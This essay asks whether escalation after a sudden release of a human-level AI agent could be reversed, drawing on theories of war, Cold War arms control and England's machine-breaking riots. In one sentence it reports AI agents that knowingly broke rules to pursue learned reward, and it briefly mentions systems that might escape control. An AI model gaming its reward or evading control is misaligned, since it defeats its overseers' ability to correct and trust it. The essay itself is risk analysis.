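# Can escalation be undone after the sudden release of a highly capable AI system?

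## What escalation is, and what it would mean to undo it

Escalation is a sequence of moves in which each side answers the other with something more damaging or threatening. Scholars of war use the word for arms races and crises, but disputes between employers and workers, or between governments and crowds, can escalate too. Some escalations are later reversed, as when troops go home or a tariff lapses, while others only stop, and both sides stay where the last move left them. If a company or state released, with little warning, an AI system able to do most of the work people now do at a computer, it is an open question whether the resulting escalation would be reversed or only stop.

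A highly capable AI system here means a human-level agent that carries out most tasks a skilled person can do at a computer, over long periods and with little supervision. Its release is sudden if it becomes available, or people learn that it exists, faster than firms, governments and rival states can adjust. The definition includes people learning about the system because a government can react before anyone has sold it.

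Trouble could spread from a sudden release through three chains of events. In one, firms replace remote employees with agents that do similar work and cost less, and people lose their jobs. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, thinks politicians would find these job losses hard to dismiss because they would occur across regions and affect young, wealthy and politically influential people.

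Job loss may then lead to unrest. Leicht worries less about riots than about how frightened governments might react, such as by cracking down on the technology or promising welfare they can't afford to sustain. But unrest doesn't necessarily follow. Much work is partly physical, a state can pay people who lose their jobs, and many alarming technologies have arrived without a mass revolt. However, monthly payments would replace people's wages but not the careers they had spent twenty years building.

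A release can lead to racing between states even without job losses. A government that expects a rival to pull ahead may strike first, or may move against a neighbour before that neighbour has advanced AI to protect it. Leicht cites as precedents Japan and Russia in 1904, Germany in 1914 and the American atomic bomb project of the 1940s. In each case, fear of a rival's future strength fed the escalation.

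Nobody has yet had to undo escalation after the sudden release of a highly capable AI system. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and pointed to agents that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of the reward they had learned to seek. Many forecasters now expect AI that matches people at most mental work within a decade, and a few writers think it is already here. But programming is only part of what people do at computers, and companies have mostly released these agents in successive versions, so buyers and governments had usually seen a weaker one first. Every precedent, from the nuclear build-up to a recalled AI model, therefore matches the question only in part.

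### Release as an act of aggression

According to an argument from spring 2023, deploying a human-level agent is an act of aggression even if the agent does exactly what its makers intend.

The argument starts with an AI agent that might not obey. Whoever builds a system that could escape control risks the lives of people who never agreed to that risk. If the system does obey, it serves whoever controls it more faithfully than any army or company ever has, because soldiers and employees can refuse, leak or mutiny. People who hold other values therefore have reason to resist, and some of them command nuclear weapons. In an accompanying thought experiment, the builder sits at a button that deploys the agent while each of the eight billion people alive files past with a loaded gun and permission to use it. On this view, few builders would survive the first hundred visitors.

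None of this requires superintelligence. A country with human-level agents would have an enormous supply of cheap mental labour, and perhaps also largely robotic forces and better missile defences, and its neighbours would know it. Proponents of this argument want companies to build specialised tools instead. They think rival states may agree to ban general agents, because each can accept going without them only if the others do too.

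The main reply is that adoption takes time, which lets people adjust. Even if an agent designed a chip ten times as efficient as today's, a factory would need six months or more to produce it. Permits and construction take years. Meanwhile, competitors copy the product and sell it to whoever pays, so no single maker's values dominate. Critics add that the same argument would apply to industrialisation, which also changed everyone's life without their consent, and that treating industrialisation as an attack would have been a mistake.

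Defenders of the aggression argument accept that if the change is slow, even enemies seldom go to war just because a neighbour has become more productive. So the disagreement is mostly about speed. The reply seems right about jobs but weaker about states, because a firm can dismiss people only as fast as it can get the agent to do their work. A rival government reacts to what it expects, and its expectations can change within hours.

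### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard explanation of why a state that only wants to be safe would join a race. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, even when neither side wants a conflict. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states mostly lack measures of that kind.

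Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began building one too, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British position was half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy, whatever the British intended, and the Germans knew it.

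Jervis explained the general problem with a hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everybody prefers the stag, but each may still chase a rabbit because he suspects that someone else is about to. In Jervis's account, this suspicion comes from how much a hunter would suffer if another deserted. A hunter who would starve if he missed a meal goes for the rabbit even when he trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait and see.

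States that could survive a surprise or a broken agreement can wait in the same way. They have what Jervis called a margin of time and error, so they need not match every weapon a rival builds, and their restraint makes the rival less afraid. The quarrel over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was about the size of that margin. Opponents thought the United States could tolerate the Soviet Union getting ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

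A sudden release directly reduces the margin for waiting to see how things turn out. Waiting looks reckless if a rival may gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on others despite their resistance. Whether AI can confer such a lead is disputed. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could find hidden submarines or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. They also report the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to weaken such threats. The fear alone may be enough to drive the security dilemma, since, as Jervis noted, leaders act on the vulnerability they feel.

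They also choose only among the options they happen to write down. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared three situations: only Britain builds a line, only Russia does, or both do. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never considered the possibility that neither would. Something similar may be happening with AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and they cite research that traces the story of a race mostly to American sources, many of them in the technology industry. They worry that China may start to race because Americans keep saying that it already is.

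The effect of unrest at home is less clear. Leicht expects disruption to produce reckless policy. Jervis's analysis suggests a partial offset, because pressing domestic needs raise the opportunity cost of weapons, and a government short of money behaves more like one that feels safe.

### The commitment problem

Wars can start for reasons other than fear. Fighting destroys things, so there is nearly always some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments still fail to agree on one.

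The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that they have reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have ruined the plan. A state with a powerful unreleased AI agent would be in much the same position. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is also harder to count than planes and missiles, so both sides could honestly expect to win.

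Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to act now. The result can be a preventive attack, which aims to stop the other state from growing stronger rather than to forestall an attack already under way. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, rushes to strike first, and disputes over things that themselves confer power, such as the Golan Heights. In each case, the problem comes from a large, rapid shift in power.

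A small calculation shows why the speed matters. Two states dispute a prize worth 100, with 10 available this year and 90 later. If they fight, the winner gets everything still to come and each side loses 15. The declining state has an even chance of winning if it fights now, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 to it. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer the 10 available this year. Next year it will offer only what the declining state could still gain by fighting.

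| The declining state's chance next year | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 35 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Attack |
| 45% | 15 | 35 | 10 + (0.45 × 90 − 15) = 35.5 | A deal exists |
| 10% | 45 | 5 | 10 + 0 = 10 | A deal exists |

The zero in the top row is the central problem. With a 10% chance of winning, fighting next year would bring the rival 0.1 × 90 − 15 = −6, so its threat to fight isn't credible and the rising state has no reason to hand anything over. The rising state might sincerely want to, since war would leave the two states with 70 between them instead of 100, and it would do better handing over 40 than fighting. But it can hand over only 10 now, and its rival can't rely on a promise of the other 30 because it will no longer be able to punish a breach.

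If war costs 15, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning, now 50%, would fall below about 44% next year. A deal is therefore possible if the chance falls by five points, but not if it falls by seven. Yet the same total decline can pass peacefully if it takes longer. Suppose a tenth of what remains of the prize falls due each year, and the declining state's chance falls from 50% to 45, 39, 33, 26 and finally 10% over five years. At every step, some offer is better than fighting, but the rising state has to give up nearly all of each year's instalment for the first four years.

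This is the strongest support that the theory of war gives to the reply about gradual adoption, but it also shows a gap in that reply. In the top row, the attacker acts on a forecast, before power has shifted. Even if an agent's effects take ten years to work through an economy, that delay does not prevent an attack by a rival government that concludes tonight that it will be helpless by next year.

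The bottom row is somewhat reassuring. Once the attacker's losses from war exceed 40, attacking is not worthwhile even in the face of collapse, and losses in a war between nuclear powers could be far greater than that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war in the run-up to superintelligence, with the commitment problem as the larger danger. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres over apparently harmless research. But they don't rule out war, because Washington risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and an AI programme that was visibly improving itself at great speed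 could look worse. An attacker loses less through sabotage short of war, which is why Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, relies on it as a deterrent.

A standoff that looks stable can also break down just because deterrence is expensive. Powell pointed out that a state may choose to fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once.

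### When an arms race dies down

Fearon and Powell wrote about single decisions. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, looked at what happens over many rounds. He described an arms race between two states, with levels of arms x and y, by a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides give how fast each state's arms grow. k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. a and b measure restraint, chiefly the burden of paying for the arms a state already has. g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The race levels off when restraint outweighs reaction (ab is greater than kl). Otherwise, with any standing grievance, it grows without limit.

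Suppose a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.5, with time in years. If a scare raises both sides' arms by the same amount and then passes, the excess shrinks at a rate of 0.5 a year and halves in about 1.4 years. With k = l = 1.2, the same excess grows at a rate of 0.2 a year and doubles in about 3.5 years. Change is slow near the border between shrinking and growth. At k = l = 0.9, the excess still shrinks but takes almost seven years to halve, so an observer two years in might well conclude that nothing was reversing.

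All of this assumes that the scare passes. If a sudden release leaves each side with a lasting grievance, even the stable race does not return to its earlier arms level. With k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, both states settle at an arms level of 20. If the grievance raises g and h to 15, both states settle at 30 and stay there after the crisis ends.

Even in the unstable case, a large enough joint cut can reverse a build-up if the two states have some standing goodwill. Suppose k = l = 1.2 and g = h = −2, where the negative values represent that goodwill. If both states have the same level of arms, their arms grow from any level above 10 and shrink from any level below it. A joint cut that brings both below 10 would therefore lead to further reductions, while after a smaller cut their arms would soon grow back.

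Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. Nobody in them looks ahead, bargains, bluffs or attacks to prevent a shift in power, so they leave out the commitment problem. They also omit companies and third states, and use a single number to represent everything a country can do. The coefficients stay fixed, although a sudden release might change them overnight.

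The assumption that matters most for AI concerns a and b, the rates at which each side's arms decline without new spending. Warships rust and crews must be paid, so a state that stops spending soon has a smaller fleet. Much of what an AI race produces costs almost nothing to keep. If a and b fall from 1 to 0.1 while k and l stay at 0.5, a race that would have died down instead doubles about every 1.7 years. It grows because what each side builds lasts longer, even though neither side has become more hostile.

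### What a state or a company can take back

Escalation is reversible if the sides can withdraw their measures and return close to where they stood before. Pausing new measures does not reverse escalation, because the existing ones stay in place.

Some measures are mechanically easy to withdraw. A company can shut down a service that runs on its own computers, a legislature can repeal a rule, and a commander can recall a deployment. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and strangers hold copies, it can't get them back. Knowledge can't be taken back either, and learning that something is possible may save a rival years of doubt about whether to try. Lost trust can recover, but no one can restore it by order. Built capacity can be partly undone. A state can demolish a data centre or close a chip factory, but it seldom wants to, and the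 people who built it still know how to build another.

Even a measure that is easy to withdraw may be hard to withdraw safely. Jervis warned that a retreat that looks normal from a small state looks like weakness from a great power and invites others to press harder. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a rival has to wonder how long the new restraint will last. In Fearon's model, a statement that a government can make without sacrifice gives the other side no information, because the government would make it whether or not it meant it. By extension, a promise to hold back persuades a rival mainly when keeping it requires a sacrifice, or when verification, meaning one party's checks that another is keeping an agreement, makes a breach visible. Timing also matters. In July 1914 Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until the 29th, and by then earlier moves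 had left Austria and Germany much less room to back down.

A real reversal meets three conditions. The side that took the measure withdraws it, rather than suspending it or replacing it with something similar. The rival responds in kind, and the earlier position returns. The rival need not be a state. It may be an employer or a union in a dispute over machines, or a competing company in a dispute over the release of a model.

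Escalation can be undone in one sense but not in another. A company that recalls an agent after three months has withdrawn the measure, but if a competitor goes on selling its own agent, the company has made a concession and got nothing in return. If every competitor follows, the market for agents is back where it was, but employers who let people go in the meantime may have learned to manage with smaller teams, and they have no obligation to rehire. The failure can be less obvious between states. Two states may each build up their arms until they are level again and call the result stability. They have restored the balance between them but not their earlier position, because both now hold more arms at greater expense.

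## The nuclear arms race: what was reversed and what was not

The Cold War is the best evidence of how far two frightened states can back down without fighting each other. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell 83 percent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 by the start of 2026. But most of that drop came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

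### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own and run every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Any national plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not need to judge whether it was peaceful. Under the proposal, the United States would also give up its bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman would not do that without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He handed the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents.

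Baruch presented his version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. The United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could make a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June, he proposed that governments outlaw the weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations.

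Each government wanted the other to take the risky step first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs until the end. If the United States then delayed giving them up, the Soviet Union could not have forced it to disarm. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would destroy its bombs, its main military advantage, within three months and then rely on the Soviet government to punish Soviet offenders. Both sides faced a commitment problem because neither could bind itself to keep its side of the bargain once the other had done its part.

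Smaller stages might have helped a little, with the Americans destroying some bombs each time the Soviets opened some plants to inspection. But American scientists would still have known how to rebuild their bombs, while inspections would have kept Soviet scientists from finishing their first.

The UN's atomic commission approved the main American points at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. Gromyko had again asked for an early ban, but the commission's report made the ban part of a full control treaty, according to a dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Soviet opposition in the Security Council then blocked the plan. Stalin might have refused any version of the plan. He had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

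### Forty years of growth and a fall

According to the data site Voronoi, the American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s, while the Soviet stockpile passed 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union therefore kept building for years after overtaking the United States. Treaties did little to slow the buildup. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, capped missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and the world total grew for another fourteen years. Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) put the cost of the American nuclear programme from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars.

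The number of warheads has fallen since 1986, but by less than it appears. Of the 12,187 warheads left, Kristensen and colleagues count about 9,745 in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, while the number available for use has started to rise again. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, expects that new warheads will soon enter stockpiles faster than the two countries dismantle old ones.

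Dismantling warheads only partly reverses the buildup. The United States keeps roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from warheads it has taken apart. Today's nuclear forces are also far more capable than those of the 1950s, so when some people compare warhead totals from the two periods, the comparison overstates how much has been reversed.

### Concessions that invite a response

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought that a state could start a reversal by itself. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he compared the arms race to two men on a seesaw over an abyss. Whenever one steps outward, the other has to do the same to keep the balance, and each further step is more dangerous. They could walk back in the same way, if one of them took a step small enough to be safe and gave the other time to match it. He called the method Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction,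 or GRIT. It works roughly as follows:

1. A government publicly announces a series of steps to reduce tension, and says when it will take the first.
2. It invites its rival to respond with some step of the rival's own choosing, but does not make this a condition.
3. It carries out the first step on time, in a way the rival can observe.
4. It continues with other small steps for a while, even if the rival does nothing or calls the whole thing propaganda.
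5. If the rival responds, the government takes larger steps. If the rival exploits a concession, the government resists that move firmly, without going further, and then resumes the series.

None of the steps may weaken the government's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which distinguishes GRIT from unilateral disarmament. Step 4 calls for patience because a suspicious rival can dismiss one concession as a trick but has more trouble explaining away a dozen that arrive on schedule. A rival might also take the concessions as proof that its pressure is working. The firm resistance in step 5 is meant to correct this, but Osgood did not really solve the problem.

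### The thaw of 1963

President Kennedy came close to following these rules in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union, announced new talks on a nuclear test ban, and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within days, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to UN observers in Yemen, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that it would stop making strategic bombers, and the United States dropped an objection to Hungary's standing at the UN.

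On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline so that messages would no longer take hours to arrive, as they had during the missile crisis. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October Kennedy approved a sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated these months as a partial test of the theory behind GRIT. The Soviets had reciprocated American moves, tension had fallen, and negotiations that had gone on for years had succeeded in weeks. He acknowledged that the gestures required little sacrifice, since the United States had just completed a large series of atmospheric tests and the bombers probably had little future anyway. Etzioni did not think this undermined the result, because the gestures were meant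 to change how each side saw the other.

However, the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moscow had accepted the hotline in principle in April and Khrushchev had agreed to receive the test-ban negotiators before Kennedy spoke. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to want better relations with Washington. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) traces the thaw to a broader settlement over Germany, in which the test ban mattered partly because it helped keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy's speech may still have helped, but with so many possible causes, we can't tell how much from this one episode.

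The treaty also avoided the inspection problem that had defeated Baruch. Kennedy wanted to ban underground tests as well, but Moscow would accept only two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted at least seven. The two sides settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside the other's borders. Each then exploded more weapons underground than it had in the atmosphere. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about ten times that by the mid-1980s. The thaw made the rivalry less dangerous for a time, but it didn't reverse the build-up.

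### The initiatives of autumn 1991

In 1991 the two sides gave up weapons. President George H. W. Bush announced unilateral measures on 27 September and invited the Soviet Union to match them. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later.

| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Bring home and destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy the same types, and nuclear mines |
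| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove them from ships and attack submarines; destroy some and store the rest | Much the same |
| Bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert |
| Long-range missiles | Take 450 off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| Other measures | Cancel several new weapons | Stop testing for a year; cut strategic warheads further than the START I treaty required |

The withdrawals were fast. By May 1992 the Russian army had moved the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics to Russia, and in July Bush reported that the American withdrawal was complete. The START I treaty, by comparison, took nine years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, also confirmed Gorbachev's promises and added some of his own.

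Nobody verified the destruction of the Soviet weapons. The pledges were not legally binding and did not provide for inspections or exchanges of data. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000, so outsiders didn't know what number the cuts started from. Russia later claimed large reductions, but American officials doubted that it had kept every promise. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that Russia has 1,794 non-strategic warheads, all in storage. Most of the Soviet tactical weapons are therefore probably gone, but the United States still objects to the remainder. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, called Russia's superiority in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

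Even with verification, the reversal might not have lasted. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles with inspectors watching. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a prohibited missile.

### Why a sacrifice can persuade

Fearon's point that statements made without sacrifice prove nothing applies to concessions too, as the political scientist Andrew Kydd explained in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A concession is a costly signal, and good evidence that the state making it is peaceful, if a hostile state would badly hurt its own plans by making it but a peaceful state would still dare to.

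Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an observer begins with a 50 percent belief that the rival is peaceful:

| What the rival does | Chance a peaceful state would do it | Chance a hostile state would do it | Belief afterwards that the rival is peaceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a cheap gesture | 100% | 90% | 53% |
| Makes a costly concession | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Makes the same concession when it can no longer afford the weapons | 90% | 60% | 60% |

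This is a problem for Osgood, who wanted the first steps to be safe, because safer steps prove less. Kydd's account of the end of the Cold War rests on much larger moves, such as Gorbachev's promise in December 1988 to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and his decision not to intervene when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989. Small steps might still be a sensible beginning if they lead to larger ones, as Osgood intended, but a state that never goes beyond the small ones shouldn't expect much trust.

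The last row of the table shows why 1991 is hard to interpret. Much of what both sides withdrew had become a burden. The Soviet economy was failing, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, and there had been an attempted coup in August, so Gorbachev had reason to cut his arsenal whatever his intentions were. Bush had reasons too. His government feared that Moscow would lose control of small nuclear weapons scattered across republics that were about to become independent. The American artillery shells in Germany had also lost their purpose, since they could reach only targets in Germany and in neighbouring countries that had recently become friendly.

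An earlier Soviet initiative supports this interpretation. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times, as Osgood would have advised, but the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. A similar method succeeded in 1991, when the main difference was the political situation. The most likely explanation is that Soviet weakness made the 1991 reversal possible and that acting without a treaty made it fast.

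### After New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to restart them, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, though it promised to respect the limits. Just before the treaty expired, Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) found no evidence of large-scale breaches. Limits can evidently survive for a few years without inspections, at least when both sides have other ways to monitor each other and neither wants to be the first to exceed the limits.

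In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The offer resembled one of Osgood's initiatives, but it included no inspections, which made it less valuable to Washington, and it left out Russia's tactical weapons and China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

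Either side could now expand its deployed arsenal quickly by putting stored warheads on missiles it already has. DiNanno pointed out that the United States keeps this option. In October, Balzer (2026) argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration would be right to use it. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, had warned senators in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead in such a race.

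Some signs point the other way. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review would put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, a requirement that has historically driven arms racing. But the review also gives tactical weapons a larger role. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, though Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first.

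In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball pointed out that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He proposed that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate cuts. A freeze would only pause the build-up, and no government has yet agreed to one.

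### What carries over to AI

The planners of 1946 wanted to prevent the destructive uses of nuclear technology while sharing its benefits widely. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines that period for lessons about later technologies. The hotline is probably the easiest Cold War measure to copy for AI, because it does not require either side to give up a capability. The United States and China announced an AI incident channel in September 2026. Copying the arms reductions would be much harder.

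Nuclear weapons are easier to count than AI models. Satellites can photograph missile silos and bombers, and under New START inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. A trained model is a file, and its owner could hide a copy almost anywhere. Governments could count data centres and advanced chips instead, but a cap on chips would leave developers free to get more work out of each chip, much as SALT's cap on launchers left both sides free to add warheads to each missile.

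Warheads also take a long time to make. Four years after Hiroshima, the United States had fewer than 200 bombs. A country that cheats on a warhead limit usually needs months or years to gain much, and its rivals can respond in that time. Building a data centre and training a model take time too, so there is some warning before a human-level agent exists. But once one exists, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, perhaps thousands on the first day.

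Nuclear artillery shells have no civilian use, so Bush could withdraw the American ones without any company losing a customer. A government that withdrew a human-level agent would take it away from everyone who had come to depend on it. In Kydd's terms, that loss would make the withdrawal a very persuasive signal, but a peaceful state would suffer the loss too, so few governments would be likely to send the signal.

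The ability to retaliate after an attack matters most. Kennedy and Bush could risk concessions because American missile submarines would have survived a Soviet attack. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AI removes this reassurance because the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence would gain so much that each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other finish first. That follows only if the winner gets a decisive advantage. A nuclear power that comes second in the AI race can survive as long as its submarines stay hidden, and it could still take small steps of the kind Osgood proposed.

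In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likens the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. American companies now have models that can find serious flaws in widely used software, and he wrote in June that China would lack an equivalent for at least six months. He fears that Beijing may act first to escape this danger. He calls for a détente based on AI arms control, in which the two countries would use their joint lead to keep such models from spreading.

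The comparison shows why a lead frightens the side without it. But the American monopoly lasted four years and ended without the preventive war that Ferguson fears now. He gives Truman's self-restraint much of the credit, though the small number of American bombs and the size of the Soviet army in Europe must have mattered too. A lead in AI that lasts only months gives the leader less time to exploit it and everyone less time to negotiate. A ban on spreading dangerous models would be harder to enforce than the ban on spreading nuclear weapons, because a thief can copy a model without anything like a uranium plant. Ferguson also writes that the world's total number of warheads is rising, but Kristensen and colleagues find that only the number in usable stockpiles is.

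Ferguson's advice to China is the weakest part of his argument. He observes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, and he thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. Negotiating may well be in China's interest, but a state that is behind can also see an agreement as a way to keep it behind. Stalin turned down the Baruch Plan when only the United States had atomic bombs. In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said his country would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage, because the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

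## Unrest over machines: England's machine-breakers and today's opposition to AI

In the early nineteenth century, England had two escalating conflicts between workers who were losing their livelihoods, employers who had bought new machines, and a government that had to decide whom to protect. Textile workers who called themselves Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and farm labourers rioted in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing between 1830 and 1832. Troops put down both movements. But after the Swing riots, many farmers stopped using the threshing machine, which the labourers hated most. This is a rare case of protest partly reversing the spread of a technology.

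### The Luddites

The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread the next year to Yorkshire and Lancashire, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. Nottingham's stocking knitters worked at home on frames rented from their masters. Wartime trade restrictions and a change in fashion had pushed the industry towards cheaper, cruder stockings. The frames were scattered through the villages, so a band of men could break one and disappear. Attackers damaged about a thousand machines in the first year, according to The Victorian Web, a site on nineteenth-century Britain. In Yorkshire the angriest workers were the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. They were losing their work to gig mills and shearing frames, as History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* explains.

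Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that the Nottingham knitters did not particularly object to new machines. They broke old and new frames alike to win concessions on wages and other matters, as English workers had done for about a century. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". It was practical because badly paid workers had no strike fund, and a broken frame guaranteed that nobody could take a striker's place. Northumberland miners won a sizeable raise in the 1740s after burning pit-head machinery in riots. A master could end such a dispute by paying more, but higher pay would not have satisfied the croppers, because the machines removed the need for their skill.

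The government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York and transported others to the colonies. Parliament reduced the penalty to transportation at the end of 1813, when the attacks had died down, and restored the death penalty in 1817 after the attacks resumed.

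The Luddites gained little. The House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the stocking trade, but the Lords rejected it. The government lifted its trade restrictions in June 1812, mostly because manufacturers wanted it to, but within days a war with the United States closed off much of the trade again. The main wave of attacks was over by December. EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes this partly to repression and partly to economic recovery. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) cites figures showing that the number of gig mills in Yorkshire increased from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, by which time more than a third of the croppers there were out of work.

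### Captain Swing

The farm labourers had a simpler complaint, which was that threshing machines threatened their winter income. In winter, when farms had little other work, they beat the grain out of the wheat by hand, and this threshing provided up to half of their income for the season, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). A worker could thresh five times as much with a horse-driven machine as by hand, and ten times as much with a water-driven one.

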